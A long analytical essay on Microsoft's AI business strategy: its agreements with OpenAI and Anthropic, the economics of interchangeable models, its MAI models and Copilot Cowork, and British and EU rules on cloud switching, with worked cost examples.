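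The first two businesses earn about 91 per cent of the profit, and both use AI models. For the office business, a model is mainly an expense. Microsoft runs one every time someone asks Copilot a question, and it says growing use of its AI products is part of the reason its cloud gross margin fell to 66 per cent. The cloud business also sells models, but it earns money on storage, databases and security whichever model a customer picks. Microsoft told investors in April that more than 10,000 customers had used more than one model on Foundry, Azure's service for building AI applications.

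Microsoft has no leading model of its own and may not expect one soon. On a call in October, it told investors that its MAI models should approach the abilities of leading models within three to six months of those models' release, according to AlphaSense's summary, *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. Microsoft would therefore benefit if most customers were satisfied with models a few months behind the best.

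Microsoft also has reason to fear the model makers. If Anthropic or OpenAI can sell an agent that reads a company's files and does the work, customers may care less about the software that produced those files. *Nadella's Flip-Flop*, a March 2026 analysis in the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, argues that Microsoft would struggle to keep most of the profit if one company supplied the model, the harness and the customer's data as a package. This defensive motive may be the stronger one, because Microsoft's entire stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion in October 2025, less than its office business earns in two years of operating profit.

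### The agreements with OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. By June 2026 it had promised $13 billion and paid $11.9 billion of it. After OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business in October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it held roughly 27 per cent of that business. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

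Some of the October terms were to last only until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can match people at most valuable work. Until then, developers had to go through Azure to build OpenAI's models into their own products.

That restriction caused trouble within months. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and to offer OpenAI's agent platform, Frontier, on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft thought this would break the contract and considered suing, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by MBI Deep Dives. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, notes that Microsoft never took legal action. On 27 April, Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms (Microsoft, 2026).

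| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can sell | Access for developers on Azure only, until AGI | Any cloud, though normally on Azure first |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until AGI | The same share through 2030, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |

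Neither announcement gives the percentage. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Get 27% of OpenAI, Access to AI Models Until 2032* puts OpenAI's payments at 20 per cent of its revenue, citing unnamed people familiar with the agreement. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) gives the same figure.

The April agreement lets OpenAI sell the same product to Microsoft's competitors, a freedom Microsoft once kept in its own dealings with IBM. Customers no longer need Azure to use OpenAI's models, so OpenAI can help to commoditise clouds while Microsoft tries to do the same to models.

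Microsoft reported a stake in OpenAI of about 25 per cent in its 10-K. The 27 per cent figure that people still quote is slightly out of date, because OpenAI has since issued shares to other investors. The stake would have been 32.5 per cent without OpenAI's funding rounds shortly before the October deal.

OpenAI is also one of Microsoft's largest customers. It brought in $24.1 billion in the year to June, including its revenue-share payments, or about 7 per cent of Microsoft's sales. In the next quarter alone it brought in $10 billion, or about 11 per cent, according to Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. That is more than Microsoft made that quarter from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licences and Surface devices combined. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reports an analysis of Microsoft's filings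 that found OpenAI accounts for an even larger share of Microsoft's AI revenue.

### The agreement with Anthropic

Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced a partnership in November 2025. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure. Microsoft (2026) recorded a gain of $3.2 billion on its investment in the quarter to June.

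Microsoft still owns a much smaller share of Anthropic than of OpenAI. In its 10-K, Microsoft lists $12.4 billion of investments that it records at cost and adjusts when a new price becomes known. Its Anthropic shares are probably among them. Even if they made up the whole amount, Microsoft would own about 1.3 per cent of Anthropic at the $965 billion valuation investors gave it in May.

### A $100 job

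In a made-up example, a customer pays $100 for a finished piece of AI work, such as a reviewed contract. The model maker gets $60 and spends $10 on the job, for a profit of $50. The platform, which supplies the harness, the data and the security, gets $40 and spends $20, for a profit of $20. If competition then cuts the model's price to $10, the model maker's profit disappears.

The customer and the platform can now divide $50 between them. If other platforms offer much the same service, the platform can't raise its fee, and the customer saves the full $50. The platform then gains only if the lower price leads customers to buy more work. If they buy twice as much, its profit doubles to $40. A platform that customers can't easily leave might instead raise its fee from $40 to $90. The customer would still pay $100, and the platform would collect the $50 that used to go to the model maker.

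If the platform is Microsoft and the model maker is OpenAI, Microsoft bears $12.50 of the lost $50 because it owns a quarter of OpenAI.

| After the model's price falls to $10 | Customer pays per job | Platform's extra profit | Loss on the OpenAI stake | Microsoft's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same fee, same number of jobs | $50 | $0 | $12.50 | −$12.50 |
| Same fee, twice as many jobs | $50 | $20 | $12.50 | $7.50 |
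| Fee rises to $65, same number of jobs | $75 | $25 | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| Fee rises to $90, same number of jobs | $100 | $50 | $12.50 | $37.50 |

If *L* is the profit that OpenAI loses, *g* the fraction of it that Microsoft picks up elsewhere, and *s* Microsoft's stake, then:

net gain = *gL* − *sL*

Microsoft gains only if it captures a larger share of each dollar OpenAI loses than the share of OpenAI it owns. With the 27 per cent stake it held in October 2025, it had to capture more than 27 cents of each dollar. With today's stake, it needs more than 25 cents. If Microsoft leaves its fee at $40, customers would have to buy about 63 per cent more work for it to break even.

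This arithmetic changes if the model that gets cheaper belongs to Anthropic. Microsoft would need to capture little more than one cent of each dollar Anthropic loses, so it can gain from cheaper Claude models even if its customers keep nearly all the savings. But it would not want Anthropic to lose so much that it couldn't pay for its $30 billion of computing.

OpenAI currently makes losses, so a price cut would increase those losses rather than reduce a profit. The calculation is much the same, because bigger losses also make a company worth less to its shareholders. The value of Microsoft's OpenAI shares would fall, perhaps years before OpenAI paid any dividend.

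### Revenue sharing and resale

The revenue share raises the amount that Microsoft needs to capture. Suppose OpenAI loses a dollar of revenue because its prices fall, while its costs stay the same. Microsoft receives 20 cents less in revenue share. OpenAI bears the other 80 cents, and a quarter of that also falls on Microsoft as a shareholder. With *r* as the revenue share, the break-even point is:

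*r* + *s*(1 − *r*) = 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.40

So Microsoft gains only if it captures more than 40 cents of each lost dollar. In the example, raising its fee to $65 would now leave it $5 better off instead of $12.50.

The cap could bring the break-even point back down. If OpenAI would reach the cap before the payments end in 2030 even with lower prices, those prices would only delay some of the money, and Microsoft would need to capture little more than 25 cents. The companies did not publish the amount when they announced the cap.

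Microsoft's gain is less clear for OpenAI's models, which it sells itself. It no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue, so the April agreement appears to let it keep what customers pay for those models on Azure. Each dollar cut from their price would therefore cost Microsoft the full dollar, rather than 25 or 40 cents. When Copilot runs on an OpenAI model, Microsoft already gets the technology without a revenue share and pays mainly for computing.

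For now, Microsoft has conflicting interests in whether OpenAI's models get cheaper, but a fairly simple interest in cheaper models from everyone else. That will change, because its stake in OpenAI has been shrinking, the revenue share ends in 2030 and the licence runs out after 2032. Microsoft may then have to buy OpenAI's models at the market price. According to Stratechery, when Ben Thompson suggested to Nadella in June that time was running out on this access, Nadella replied that "there's five years of it". Microsoft will be in a much better position to negotiate in 2032 if its customers can use any model by then.

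### How the strategy could go wrong

How much Azure gains from a cheap model depends on why the model is cheap. If the price falls because the model's maker accepts a lower profit, each job needs as much computing as before, and Azure can charge for it. If the price falls because a small model does the job with a tenth of the computing, customers have to run ten times as many jobs to keep Azure's computers equally busy. Nadella says Microsoft is short of capacity and turns some AI start-ups away, so this wouldn't hurt the company much at the moment. It could hurt a great deal if demand slowed after Microsoft had finished its new data centres.

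A price war could also hurt OpenAI, Azure's biggest AI customer. Nadella told Stratechery that "every day OpenAI does well, Microsoft does well", and Microsoft earns so much revenue from OpenAI that he has good reason to mean it. He also said that a cloud business can't depend on one model company, and that he expects OpenAI and Anthropic to build their own data centres over time. Microsoft would therefore prefer OpenAI to earn enough to pay its bills, but not enough to do without Azure.

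The model could instead turn out to be the part customers can't do without. Thompson, whom MBI Deep Dives quotes, argues that profits flow away from interchangeable parts of an industry and towards companies that combine parts into something distinctive. Apple earns far more than other computer makers because its hardware comes with its own software. If the best agents need a model and a harness built for each other, Anthropic and OpenAI could end up in a position like Apple's, and companies that bet on interchangeable models might be left with worse products.

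Spolsky's essay also warns against commoditising too much. Giving away software made sense for Sun Microsystems because it sold computers, but Sun also promoted Java, which let the same program run on anyone's machine and so gave customers less reason to buy Sun's. Spolsky asked what Sun would have left to profit from. Microsoft could run into the same problem, since customers who can plug any model into its harness may also be able to plug those models into a competitor's. A reader who replied to *Satya's Convenient Truth*, an essay by Saanya Ojha, made a similar point, that the company whose layer becomes a commodity second keeps the margin.

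### From one model to many

Nadella used to argue for nearly the opposite of what he recommends now. On an earnings call in October 2023, he said that ChatGPT, Bing's chatbot and all of Microsoft's Copilots shared the same model, and presented this as an advantage. Microsoft could train one model, run it at huge scale and spread the cost over every product. At the time, Microsoft had exclusive commercial access to what was widely considered the best model in the world.

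A month later OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, and he returned within days. MBI Deep Dives thinks the episode exposed the danger of depending on another company's model, and that Nadella softened his tone afterwards. In October 2024 GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, began offering models from Anthropic and Google as well as OpenAI. By March 2025 Nadella was saying models were becoming commodities.

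That November, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Nadella said that companies that make models might suffer a "winner's curse". Economists use the term for auctions, where the company that wins an oil field is often the one that most overestimated how much oil was there. Nadella used it more loosely, to mean that a laboratory could do the hard work of building the best model, and a rival could then make it a commodity with a single copy. The company with the data and the customers would then do better than the inventor.

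At an investor conference in March 2026, Nadella said companies would want several models and should keep the harness and their data separate from any one model, so that a model maker could not take over all three. In June he told Stratechery that he had first thought of models as simple services that answer a request and remember nothing, then as something like databases, and had since concluded that "they're really more than that".

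Nadella's forecast that models will become commodities has changed less than his confidence in it. In 2025 he described a winner's curse, in which a company builds a model that its rivals can easily copy. Such a company shouldn't be able to hollow out industries, so that prediction and his 2026 warning can't both describe what will happen if nobody acts. Both can be true only if models become commodities because customers take his advice, which would make his June essay partly an attempt to bring about what he predicted in 2025.

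Nadella's change of position suited Microsoft at every stage, since the company favoured one model when it had exclusive access to the best one, and many models as that exclusivity weakened. But OpenAI's clear lead in October 2023 had also gone by 2026, when Anthropic and Google were making models just as good or better. An executive with no stake in the outcome might well have changed his mind too, so we can't tell from the reversal alone whether Nadella was following his interests or the evidence.

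### Does the motive matter?

Sofi makes the most complete version of the charge, arguing that Nadella warns about concentration among model makers in a way that steers money towards cloud providers, where Microsoft is strong "whichever model wins". MBI Deep Dives says more bluntly that Nadella "needs" models to become interchangeable plug-ins so that Microsoft's tools can capture the profit. Ojha notes that the essay is tactful, because Nadella can say that frontier models are unstable without an ecosystem instead of telling OpenAI that its product is becoming a commodity.

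None of the three concludes that Nadella is wrong. Sofi calls the advice "still worth taking", because a company that can change models is less exposed to a supplier's price rises. MBI Deep Dives accepts that the argument makes sense for business customers and points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have their own interests in selling a complete package. Ojha thinks Nadella is "probably right". She writes that a company is in "a hostage situation" if its AI strategy is to hope that a lab will keep its prices reasonable and not withdraw the model.

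Nadella's argument should be judged on its evidence, whatever his motive. An insurer can check for itself whether its test cases still work after it changes models. Other people collected the evidence on what imports did to American factory towns and what people tell pollsters about AI, and anyone can examine it.

The motive matters much more when people have to rely on his judgment. He said in March that he was "pretty clear" about how the industry would develop. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that models will become interchangeable. Suppose also that Nadella would predict it 95 per cent of the time if it were true and 90 per cent of the time if it were false, since the prediction is good for Microsoft either way. After hearing him make it, that person should put the chance at:

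0.5 × 0.95 ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

His prediction has moved the estimate by about one percentage point. His reasons might move it further, but their effect would be the same if someone else gave them.

The same caution applies to results that only Microsoft can see, such as the savings it reports from the tuned butter model. Nadella's admissions, such as that an earlier wave of fine-tuning had not worked, deserve more trust because they don't help him sell anything.

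Self-interest probably affects what Nadella leaves out more than what he says. A salesman can mislead a customer without lying by discussing only the risks his product reduces. Nadella urges companies to make sure they can leave their model supplier, but as Sofi observes, he never mentions that building everything on one cloud can make that cloud harder to leave.

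## What has Microsoft done to make models cheaper and easier to swap?

Since June 2026 Microsoft has built its own cheap models and opened Copilot Cowork, its agent for office work, to OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. It still pays to use both companies' models for difficult work. It has also begun charging Cowork customers by usage, so their bills rise with each extra task, though a cheaper model can lower them.

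### Seven models of its own

Microsoft announced seven MAI models on 2 June. MAI-Thinking-1, a general reasoning model, and MAI-Code-1-Flash, a small programming model, handle text. The other five generate images, transcribe speech or generate speech. Suleyman (2026), in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, described the aim as "long term self-sufficiency for Microsoft and our partners". Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft also wanted models it could license to companies for tuning, and that he saw no point in designing AI chips without a model to design them around. According to Suleyman, designing chips and models together has already made Microsoft's systems 1.4 times as efficient. If that means 1.4 times as many tokens for the same money, each token costs about 29 per cent less.

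Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that the model scored 97 per cent on the 2025 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students, and roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Professional raters from the company Surge preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a blind comparison on 1,276 tasks, but Microsoft doesn't give the margin. Microsoft also took its rivals' benchmark scores from those companies' own publications, so test conditions may have differed.

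These competing models were not the strongest available. Cowork was offering Opus 4.8 by mid-June, and Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after Microsoft's announcement. Microsoft had built a good mid-range model. When Ben Thompson of Stratechery asked whether the MAI models were meant to be fully competitive with the leading ones, Nadella answered, "They are." By October, Microsoft was more modest, telling investors that its models should come within three to six months of the leaders.

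There is less evidence about price. Microsoft offered MAI-Thinking-1 to selected partners without publishing a price, according to Digital Applied (2026), and described MAI-Code-1-Flash only as comparable to Haiku, Anthropic's small model, "but cheaper". It promised to sell the models through the outside services OpenRouter, Fireworks and Baseten as well as through Azure. That fits Nadella's advice better than the licences Microsoft announced in November, which let customers run their tuned copies only on Azure.

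### Were they trained on other models' outputs?

In his original post, Suleyman claimed "zero distillation" for all seven models, meaning that Microsoft had trained none of them on another model's answers. Six days later, he had replaced that phrase with "we don't distill from other labs" and changed "We train from scratch" to "We train our reasoning models from scratch". The explanation may be innocent, since developers often make a small, fast model by distilling a larger one of their own, which would contradict "zero distillation" but not the claim about other labs.

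Microsoft also backed away from a claim about its training data. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, had quoted its claim that MAI-Thinking-1 learned from "commercially licensed" data. He then read the technical paper, which describes crawling 1.2 trillion public web pages and filtering them down to 794 billion. By 8 June Microsoft was calling the data "traceable" and "enterprise-grade" instead, though Suleyman still called it "appropriately licensed" in one place in his post. Some of the crawled pages must contain text that ChatGPT or Claude wrote. Microsoft used a detector to find and remove websites full of such text, so the rest probably had little influence on the model.

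Nadella's own account is harder to fit with the promise. He told Stratechery that Microsoft avoids distillation while it is improving its models, but that "at the very end" it gets some of its performance gains from OpenAI's technology through "RKLD". The abbreviation usually stands for reverse Kullback–Leibler distillation. The model in training (the student) writes an answer, and a stronger model (the teacher) works out how likely it would have been to choose each token. Training then reduces this quantity:

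D = Σ p(student) × log [p(student) ÷ p(teacher)]

The sum covers every possible next token, and *p* is the probability each model gives it. If the two models assign the same probabilities, D is zero. If the student gives a token a 50 per cent chance and the teacher gives it 5 per cent, that token adds 0.5 × log 10, or about 1.15, to D, so training lowers the probability the student gives it.

Nadella may have meant only the models that Microsoft tunes for its own products, so MAI-Thinking-1 could still be free of distillation. But the broader statement that Microsoft doesn't distil from other labs is true only if it excludes technology Microsoft has licensed. Microsoft's customers can't distil from OpenAI in the same way, because OpenAI's terms forbid them to build competing models from its outputs. Some of the savings Microsoft advertises may therefore depend on its agreement with OpenAI,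 which lasts through 2032.

### Choosing a model in Copilot Cowork

In early June Nadella and Thompson gave different accounts of whether Cowork could use GPT. Both were probably right, because Cowork was still in preview and its models were changing. On 16 June, Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026) announced that Cowork ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only customers in Frontier, the company's early-access programme, could use GPT-5.5.

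*The Wall Street Journal* reported a few days later that Cowork users could choose among models. They could, but outside Frontier the only options were two Anthropic models. In its documentation from that month, Microsoft also described a mode in which Sonnet does the work and the more expensive Opus reviews it, a way to save money without changing supplier.

| 2026 | Anthropic models in Cowork | OpenAI models | Microsoft's own |
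|---|---|---|---|
| Early June | Yes | Not documented, though Nadella was using GPT | None documented |
| 16 June | Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5, in Frontier only | "Cowork 1" promised within weeks |
| 17 November | Fable 5.2 added | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol added | A model that sets how hard the others think |

The November entries come from *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026), which Microsoft wrote for its autumn conference. Microsoft had added all three outside models within the previous week, so customers now get new Anthropic and OpenAI models soon after release. Nadella had promised Thompson that every Microsoft product would offer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and MAI, along with any the customer brought. Cowork has the Anthropic and OpenAI models he promised, but Microsoft named no MAI text model among the additions.

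Most customers may never use the menu, because Microsoft advises them to leave it on Auto, which picks a model for them. A newer version of Auto can split a job among several models at once, though it was still in Frontier in November. Auto gives Microsoft much of the bargaining power that Nadella wants companies to have, because Microsoft can move a huge number of tasks from one AI lab to another. Customers can still override Auto, and their administrators can turn off individual models.

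### Paying by the task

Cowork users need a Copilot licence, which costs $30 a month according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), and then pay for each task in credits worth one cent each. The price depends on which model the task uses, what information it retrieves, which tools it calls and how long it runs. In Axios' *Microsoft weighs DeepSeek for Copilot Cowork* (2026), Charles Lamanna, who runs Copilot, said Microsoft couldn't offer unlimited use because some users ran hundreds of tasks a week. If a task cost $1, an employee who ran 300 a week would cost about $1,300 a month, more than 40 times the licence fee.

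Microsoft claims that Cowork was 30 to 40 per cent cheaper per prompt than Anthropic's Claude Cowork connected to the same office data. Microsoft's staff ran 12 prompts a total of 125 times. Both products used Opus 4.8, so none of the saving came from a cheaper model. Microsoft credits a system that finds the right information and tools more efficiently, though its own pricing must matter too.

The comparison appears to leave out the Copilot licence, which costs $30 per user each month. If a task costs $1 in Claude Cowork and 65 cents in Copilot Cowork, a company that bought Copilot only for these tasks would need to run about 86 per user each month to recover the licence fee, ignoring what it pays for a Claude subscription. Many companies already have the licence for other reasons, so they save money from the first task.

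### DeepSeek and Cowork 1

Lamanna's problem with heavy users also gave Microsoft a reason to look for a cheaper model. On 16 June Microsoft told Axios that it was exploring a tuned version of DeepSeek V4, or another open model, for Cowork. Customers could decline to use the model, which would run entirely on Azure, so their data would not go to DeepSeek. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, Microsoft would pay for computers but not for another company's tokens.

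Microsoft's own announcement that day didn't mention DeepSeek, but it promised a tuned model called Cowork 1 "in the coming weeks" that would cost substantially less and be adjusted to remove "model bias". Axios reported the same timing for the open model, and changes to reduce its bias, so Cowork 1 was very likely the name for whichever open model Microsoft chose. TestingCatalog's *Microsoft evaluates different open models for Cowork* reported that Microsoft was testing others besides DeepSeek and had put none into production. It also noted the awkward position of Microsoft's own model-builders, who would have to outperform models the company could get from outside.

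Axios expected criticism of a Chinese model inside an American office product. OpenAI and Anthropic had a more specific grievance, since both had accused DeepSeek of training on their models' outputs without permission. That accusation would have been uncomfortable for Microsoft, which had just advertised its own models as free of other laboratories' work. The two partners also stood to lose business, because Microsoft no longer needed Claude or GPT for the tasks it moved to DeepSeek.

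Microsoft told Axios it would confirm its choice within weeks, but it does not appear to have announced it. Neither DeepSeek nor Cowork 1 was among the models it presented as new in November. Microsoft could have introduced a cheap model without announcing it, because its June documentation allows it to run Copilot on other models that it hosts itself. Customers would see the change, because Cowork labels each response with the model that produced it.

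### From July to November

Nadella continued to describe models as replaceable, telling investors in July that keeping the harness separate lets a company swap out any model. That month, the newsletter *GPT-5.6 will see a wider release this week* reported on Copilot reducing its reliance on GPT and Claude. Yet OpenAI provided about 11 per cent of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September, so Microsoft was promoting substitutes for the models of one of its largest customers.

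In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development. Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity* reports that Nadella backed deliberate pacing and again urged companies to control their own data. A slowdown at the frontier would also help anyone trying to catch up, including Microsoft's MAI team.

The licensing adviser Lane Shelton (2026), in *Meter Made*, had predicted in March that the winners in AI might be the companies that "control the operating environment in which those models run". He thought Microsoft's November conference proved him right. But he also warned customers about the cost of metered AI, which can be hard to predict from month to month even when a company can change models with one click.

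### The essay of 6 December

In *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence*, an essay published on his personal website on 6 December, Nadella (2026) turned the case for cheaper models into a rule for choosing models. His first frontier is the effort to build more capable models. The second, which interests him more, is how much a company can achieve with AI for a given cost.

He takes the rule from George Stigler, an economist who asked in 1961 how long a buyer should keep looking for a better price. Suppose an insurer needs a roof repaired, and roofers' prices are spread evenly between $1,000 and $2,000. With *n* quotes, the lowest will on average be:

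1,000 + 1,000 ÷ (*n* + 1)

One quote gives $1,500, two give $1,333, three give $1,250 and four give $1,200. If each quote takes $60 of staff time, the third is worth getting because it saves $83, but the fourth saves only $50.

Nadella wants companies to treat intelligence the same way and ask "how much intelligence the task is worth". For a choice between two models, that means:

use the better model if (fall in error rate) × (cost of an error) > (extra price)

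Suppose the better model costs 30 cents more per claim and cuts the error rate from 5 to 4 per cent. If a mistake on a routine claim costs $10, the better model saves an average of 10 cents, so the insurer should use the cheaper one. The better model is worth using on a disputed claim where a mistake costs $5,000, because it saves an average of $50.

An insurer choosing a model for a claim has to guess how difficult the claim is before any model has worked on it, and a claim that looks routine may be fraudulent. Nadella proposes "decision engines", small models that choose among fixed options in milliseconds and can send each task to a suitable model. The savings depend on how often the decision engine is wrong, and he gives no figures for that.

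His best example is Unilever, the consumer-goods company, which built a system with Microsoft to process trade claims. The team began with a frontier model, built a test and collected records of the work. They then tuned open-weight models until the models did about as well on that test, "at a fraction of the cost". Nadella doesn't say what fraction, or whether the tuning records included the frontier model's answers, a use that its maker's terms might restrict. Still, Unilever ended up with neither a leading laboratory's model nor one of Microsoft's, so this is a fairly good case of Nadella's advice working as he describes.

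Constantin (2026), in *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs*, noted that Nadella's emphasis changed between June and December. In June he feared that a few models would take over everything. In December he writes that a more capable model adds little for many well-defined tasks, and that models are "already plenty capable" of much everyday office work. If so, companies can use older or open-weight models for that work, and nobody can charge much extra for the newest one. That would make his June warning less likely to come true for routine work, though it still applies to harder work, where a better model is worth paying for.

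He also imagines a company that adopts a new frontier model and drops it two days later for a smaller one. The insurer in the earlier example had to spend $32,000 on repairs when it changed models, so few companies could switch that often unless software made most of the repairs.

### Who does the hard work?

Microsoft does not appear to publish how much of Copilot's work its own models do, and the share would depend on how Microsoft measured it. In the newer version of Auto, for example, a Microsoft decision model sets the effort level at every step. If a 20-step task made one call to that model and one to Claude at each step, Microsoft's model would handle half the calls, but Claude would do nearly all the reasoning and account for nearly all the cost.

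The known cases suggest that Microsoft's models mostly do common, well-defined work, such as ordinary Excel tasks and short pieces of code. The company still uses other firms' models for harder work. Its security system reserved GPT-5.4 for the most difficult tenth of tasks, and the models it added to Cowork in November for general work all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. In December, Nadella told companies to begin with "the most capable model you have" and to keep sending difficult cases to frontier models.

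The newer GitHub Copilot Fusion might eventually change this. It combines several models on a single programming job, and Nadella reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had just ranked it first among coding agents. He credits the combination rather than any single model, but he doesn't name the models in it. If they include GPT or Claude, Microsoft has found a way to buy less from the AI labs but still needs them.

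Microsoft has made more progress in reducing its dependence on either lab alone. If Anthropic had withdrawn its models in mid-June, Cowork would have stopped working for every customer outside Frontier. By late November, those customers could have kept using it with GPT.

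## Would Nadella's remedy spread the benefits of AI widely?

If every company took Nadella's advice, the gains from AI would probably reach more companies than if a few laboratories kept them. But large companies and cloud providers would gain most, and the advice doesn't require companies to share their gains with the staff whose knowledge they record. Customers would benefit only where companies compete on price, whether or not those companies own learning loops.

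### The cost of leaving a cloud

Nadella judges a company's control by whether it can switch models without losing its expertise. Sofi's harder test is whether the company can "lift the whole system around the model and move it" to another cloud.

Most of the difficulty in switching clouds comes from small incompatibilities. One cloud's database may store records in a format that another's can't read directly. An agent that uses Azure's search tool needs new code to use Amazon's. Each cloud also has its own system of file permissions, which an insurer would have to recreate. Providers may charge egress fees for moving data out, and Microsoft's business software can cost more on a competitor's cloud. The trade publication cloudmagazin (2026) argues that the formats, interfaces and permissions keep customers from switching for longer than the fees do.

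Suppose an insurer wants to move its whole learning loop to a rival cloud that would charge $1.2 million a year. The figures are invented, and staff time, including engineers', costs $100 an hour.

| Part of the move | Cost |
|---|---|
| Transferring 200 terabytes at 5 cents a gigabyte | $10,000 |
| Converting records and rebuilding the search index (600 hours) | $60,000 |
| Rewriting connections to the old cloud's tools (2,000 hours) | $200,000 |
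| Recreating logins and permissions (800 hours) | $80,000 |
| Teaching 20 staff the new system (40 hours each) | $80,000 |
| Tuning a new model, because the old one can't leave | $200,000 |
| Testing and repairs | $32,000 |
| Running both clouds for three months | $300,000 |
| Total | $962,000 |

That is about 30 times the $32,000 the insurer spent when it changed only its model. If it wants to recover the cost within three years, its current provider can charge more than the rival by up to:

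cost of moving ÷ (rival's yearly price × years) = 962,000 ÷ (1,200,000 × 3) ≈ 27%

Abolishing the transfer fee would lower this only to 26 per cent. If the insurer had instead tuned an open-weight model, which it could take with it, the figure would fall to 21 per cent. AI coding agents might help too, because they can do some of the rewriting. If they halved the 3,400 hours of engineering, they would save $170,000, 17 times as much as abolishing the fee.

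Software licences differ because the insurer pays for them every year. If its database software cost $100,000 a year more on the rival cloud, the current provider could raise its prices by another 8 percentage points before the insurer had reason to leave. Providers who expect to keep a customer for years can afford generous opening discounts, so a new customer may get some of this money back in advance.

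### What the British regulator found

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in July 2025 that competition in cloud services "is not working well" (*Cloud services market investigation*, 2025). Amazon and Microsoft each had up to 40 per cent of British customers' spending. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the inquiry found that fewer than 1 per cent of customers switch provider. That figure alone is weak evidence that customers are trapped, because satisfied customers also stay, but customers told the CMA that moving data was costly and that running applications across several clouds was complicated.

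The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) records that Microsoft charged Amazon and Google much higher wholesale prices for some important software than it charged its own customers on Azure. A business that needs the software therefore has a reason to choose Azure even if a competitor's computers are better or cheaper.

In March 2026 the CMA accepted voluntary steps instead of opening a formal cloud investigation. Microsoft says in *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* that it had already abolished egress fees worldwide for customers who leave. It gave British customers 180 days to finish a free move, up from 60, and extended the offer to those who leave a single Azure service. It also agreed to charge no more than cost when customers move data between clouds they use side by side.

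*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October both companies had dropped their fees for departing customers and begun linking their data centres directly to competitors'. The CMA now wants them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move whole systems. In November it began asking developers about both problems, and it plans another update in spring 2027. In the insurer's case, the steps so far would remove the $10,000 line from the table, and the CMA's next aims would affect much larger ones.

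In IT Pro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*, Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, said that voluntary arrangements "will not provide real impact". Civo competes with Microsoft and Amazon, so Boost has an interest in tougher rules. But the CMA reported no material progress on Microsoft's licences by March, and gave this as one reason for opening a separate investigation into Microsoft's business software in May.

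On 16 October the CMA proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status", a legal label that would let the CMA set rules for the company's conduct. The proposal covers Windows, office software, security software, server operating systems and databases. The CMA must decide by 13 February 2027. EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) points out that the label would impose no rules by itself.

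The CMA also plans to use the investigation to examine whether customers can freely choose their AI tools and whether other companies can compete fairly with Copilot, according to *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* (Woollacott, 2026). This bears on Nadella's advice because Microsoft lets customers change the model inside Copilot, but an outside agent may need equally good access to a company's emails and documents before the customer can sensibly replace Copilot itself.

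Microsoft rejects the proposal. It argues that customers choose its products for their value and can use alternatives alongside them, that the scope is too broad, and that commercial success doesn't prove entrenched power. It also says that all its products, including Copilot, are open and work with others. The point about success is fair, since a product can be popular because it is good, but it doesn't address the complaint about licences, which concerns a price difference.

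Google and the Open Cloud Coalition, an industry group, support the proposal. The coalition cited an estimate by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, that Microsoft's licensing costs the British public sector about £60 million a year. That is less than £1 per person in the country. If the estimate is right, the licences' effect on competition matters more than what the government overpays.

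### The European right to leave

The European Union has gone further by giving customers a legal right to switch cloud providers. Its Data Act, whose switching rules took effect in September 2025, lets a customer end a cloud contract with at most two months' notice. The provider must then usually complete the move within 30 days, according to PYMNTS. It must also remove contractual and technical obstacles, such as terms that force a customer to keep several services together.

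From 12 January 2027 providers may no longer charge for switching at all, including for moving data out. According to A-Team Insight, they may still charge customers who use two clouds at once for data transfers, but only at cost. They may also charge a penalty for ending a contract early if they disclosed it beforehand. A provider could therefore offer a large discount for a three-year commitment and set a penalty that makes leaving in the first year unattractive.

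The law also doesn't cover the most expensive part of the move. The old provider must supply information, technical support and, where appropriate, tools, but it need not rebuild the service on the new cloud, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The European insurer would save its $10,000 and some negotiation, but would still have to pay most of the other $952,000. The January ban on transfer fees changes even less for a customer leaving Azure, because Microsoft already waives those fees.

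### Who owns a claims handler's judgment?

Nadella writes that employees will "see their expertise amplified" as their judgment becomes part of systems that can repeat it at scale. He expects the benefits to "accrue to the companies and communities around them". He doesn't mention paying the employees for what the systems learn from them.

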